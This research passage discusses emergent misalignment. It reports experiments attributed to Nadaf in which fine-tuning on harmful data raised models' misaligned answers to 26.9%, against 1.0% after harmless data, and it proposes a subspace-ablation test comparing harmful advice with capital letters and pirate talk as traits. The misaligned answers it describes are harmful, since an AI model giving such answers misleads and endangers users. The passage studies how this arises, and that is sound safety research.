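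In another of Nadaf's experiments, training on harmful data from four subjects raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats, and training on the same amount of harmless data raised it by 115.2. About nine-tenths of the change therefore did not depend on the data being harmful. But when the models wrote their own answers, 26.9% were misaligned after the harmful training and 1.0% after the harmless training. Neutral probes are well suited to studying the large change that both kinds of training produce, but the misaligned answers seem to depend on the small additional change from harmful data.

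Nadaf's method could test the objection. A researcher could train one copy of a model to write in capitals, another to give harmful advice and a third to talk like a pirate, then repeat each run with the persona subspace removed and again with the style subspace removed. If removing the persona subspace stopped only the harmful advice from spreading, the objection would be right, and neither capitals nor pirate talk would be a good stand-in for harmful behaviour. If it also stopped the pirate talk from spreading, the important difference between traits would be whether they imply a character, and a harmless character could stand in for a harmful one.
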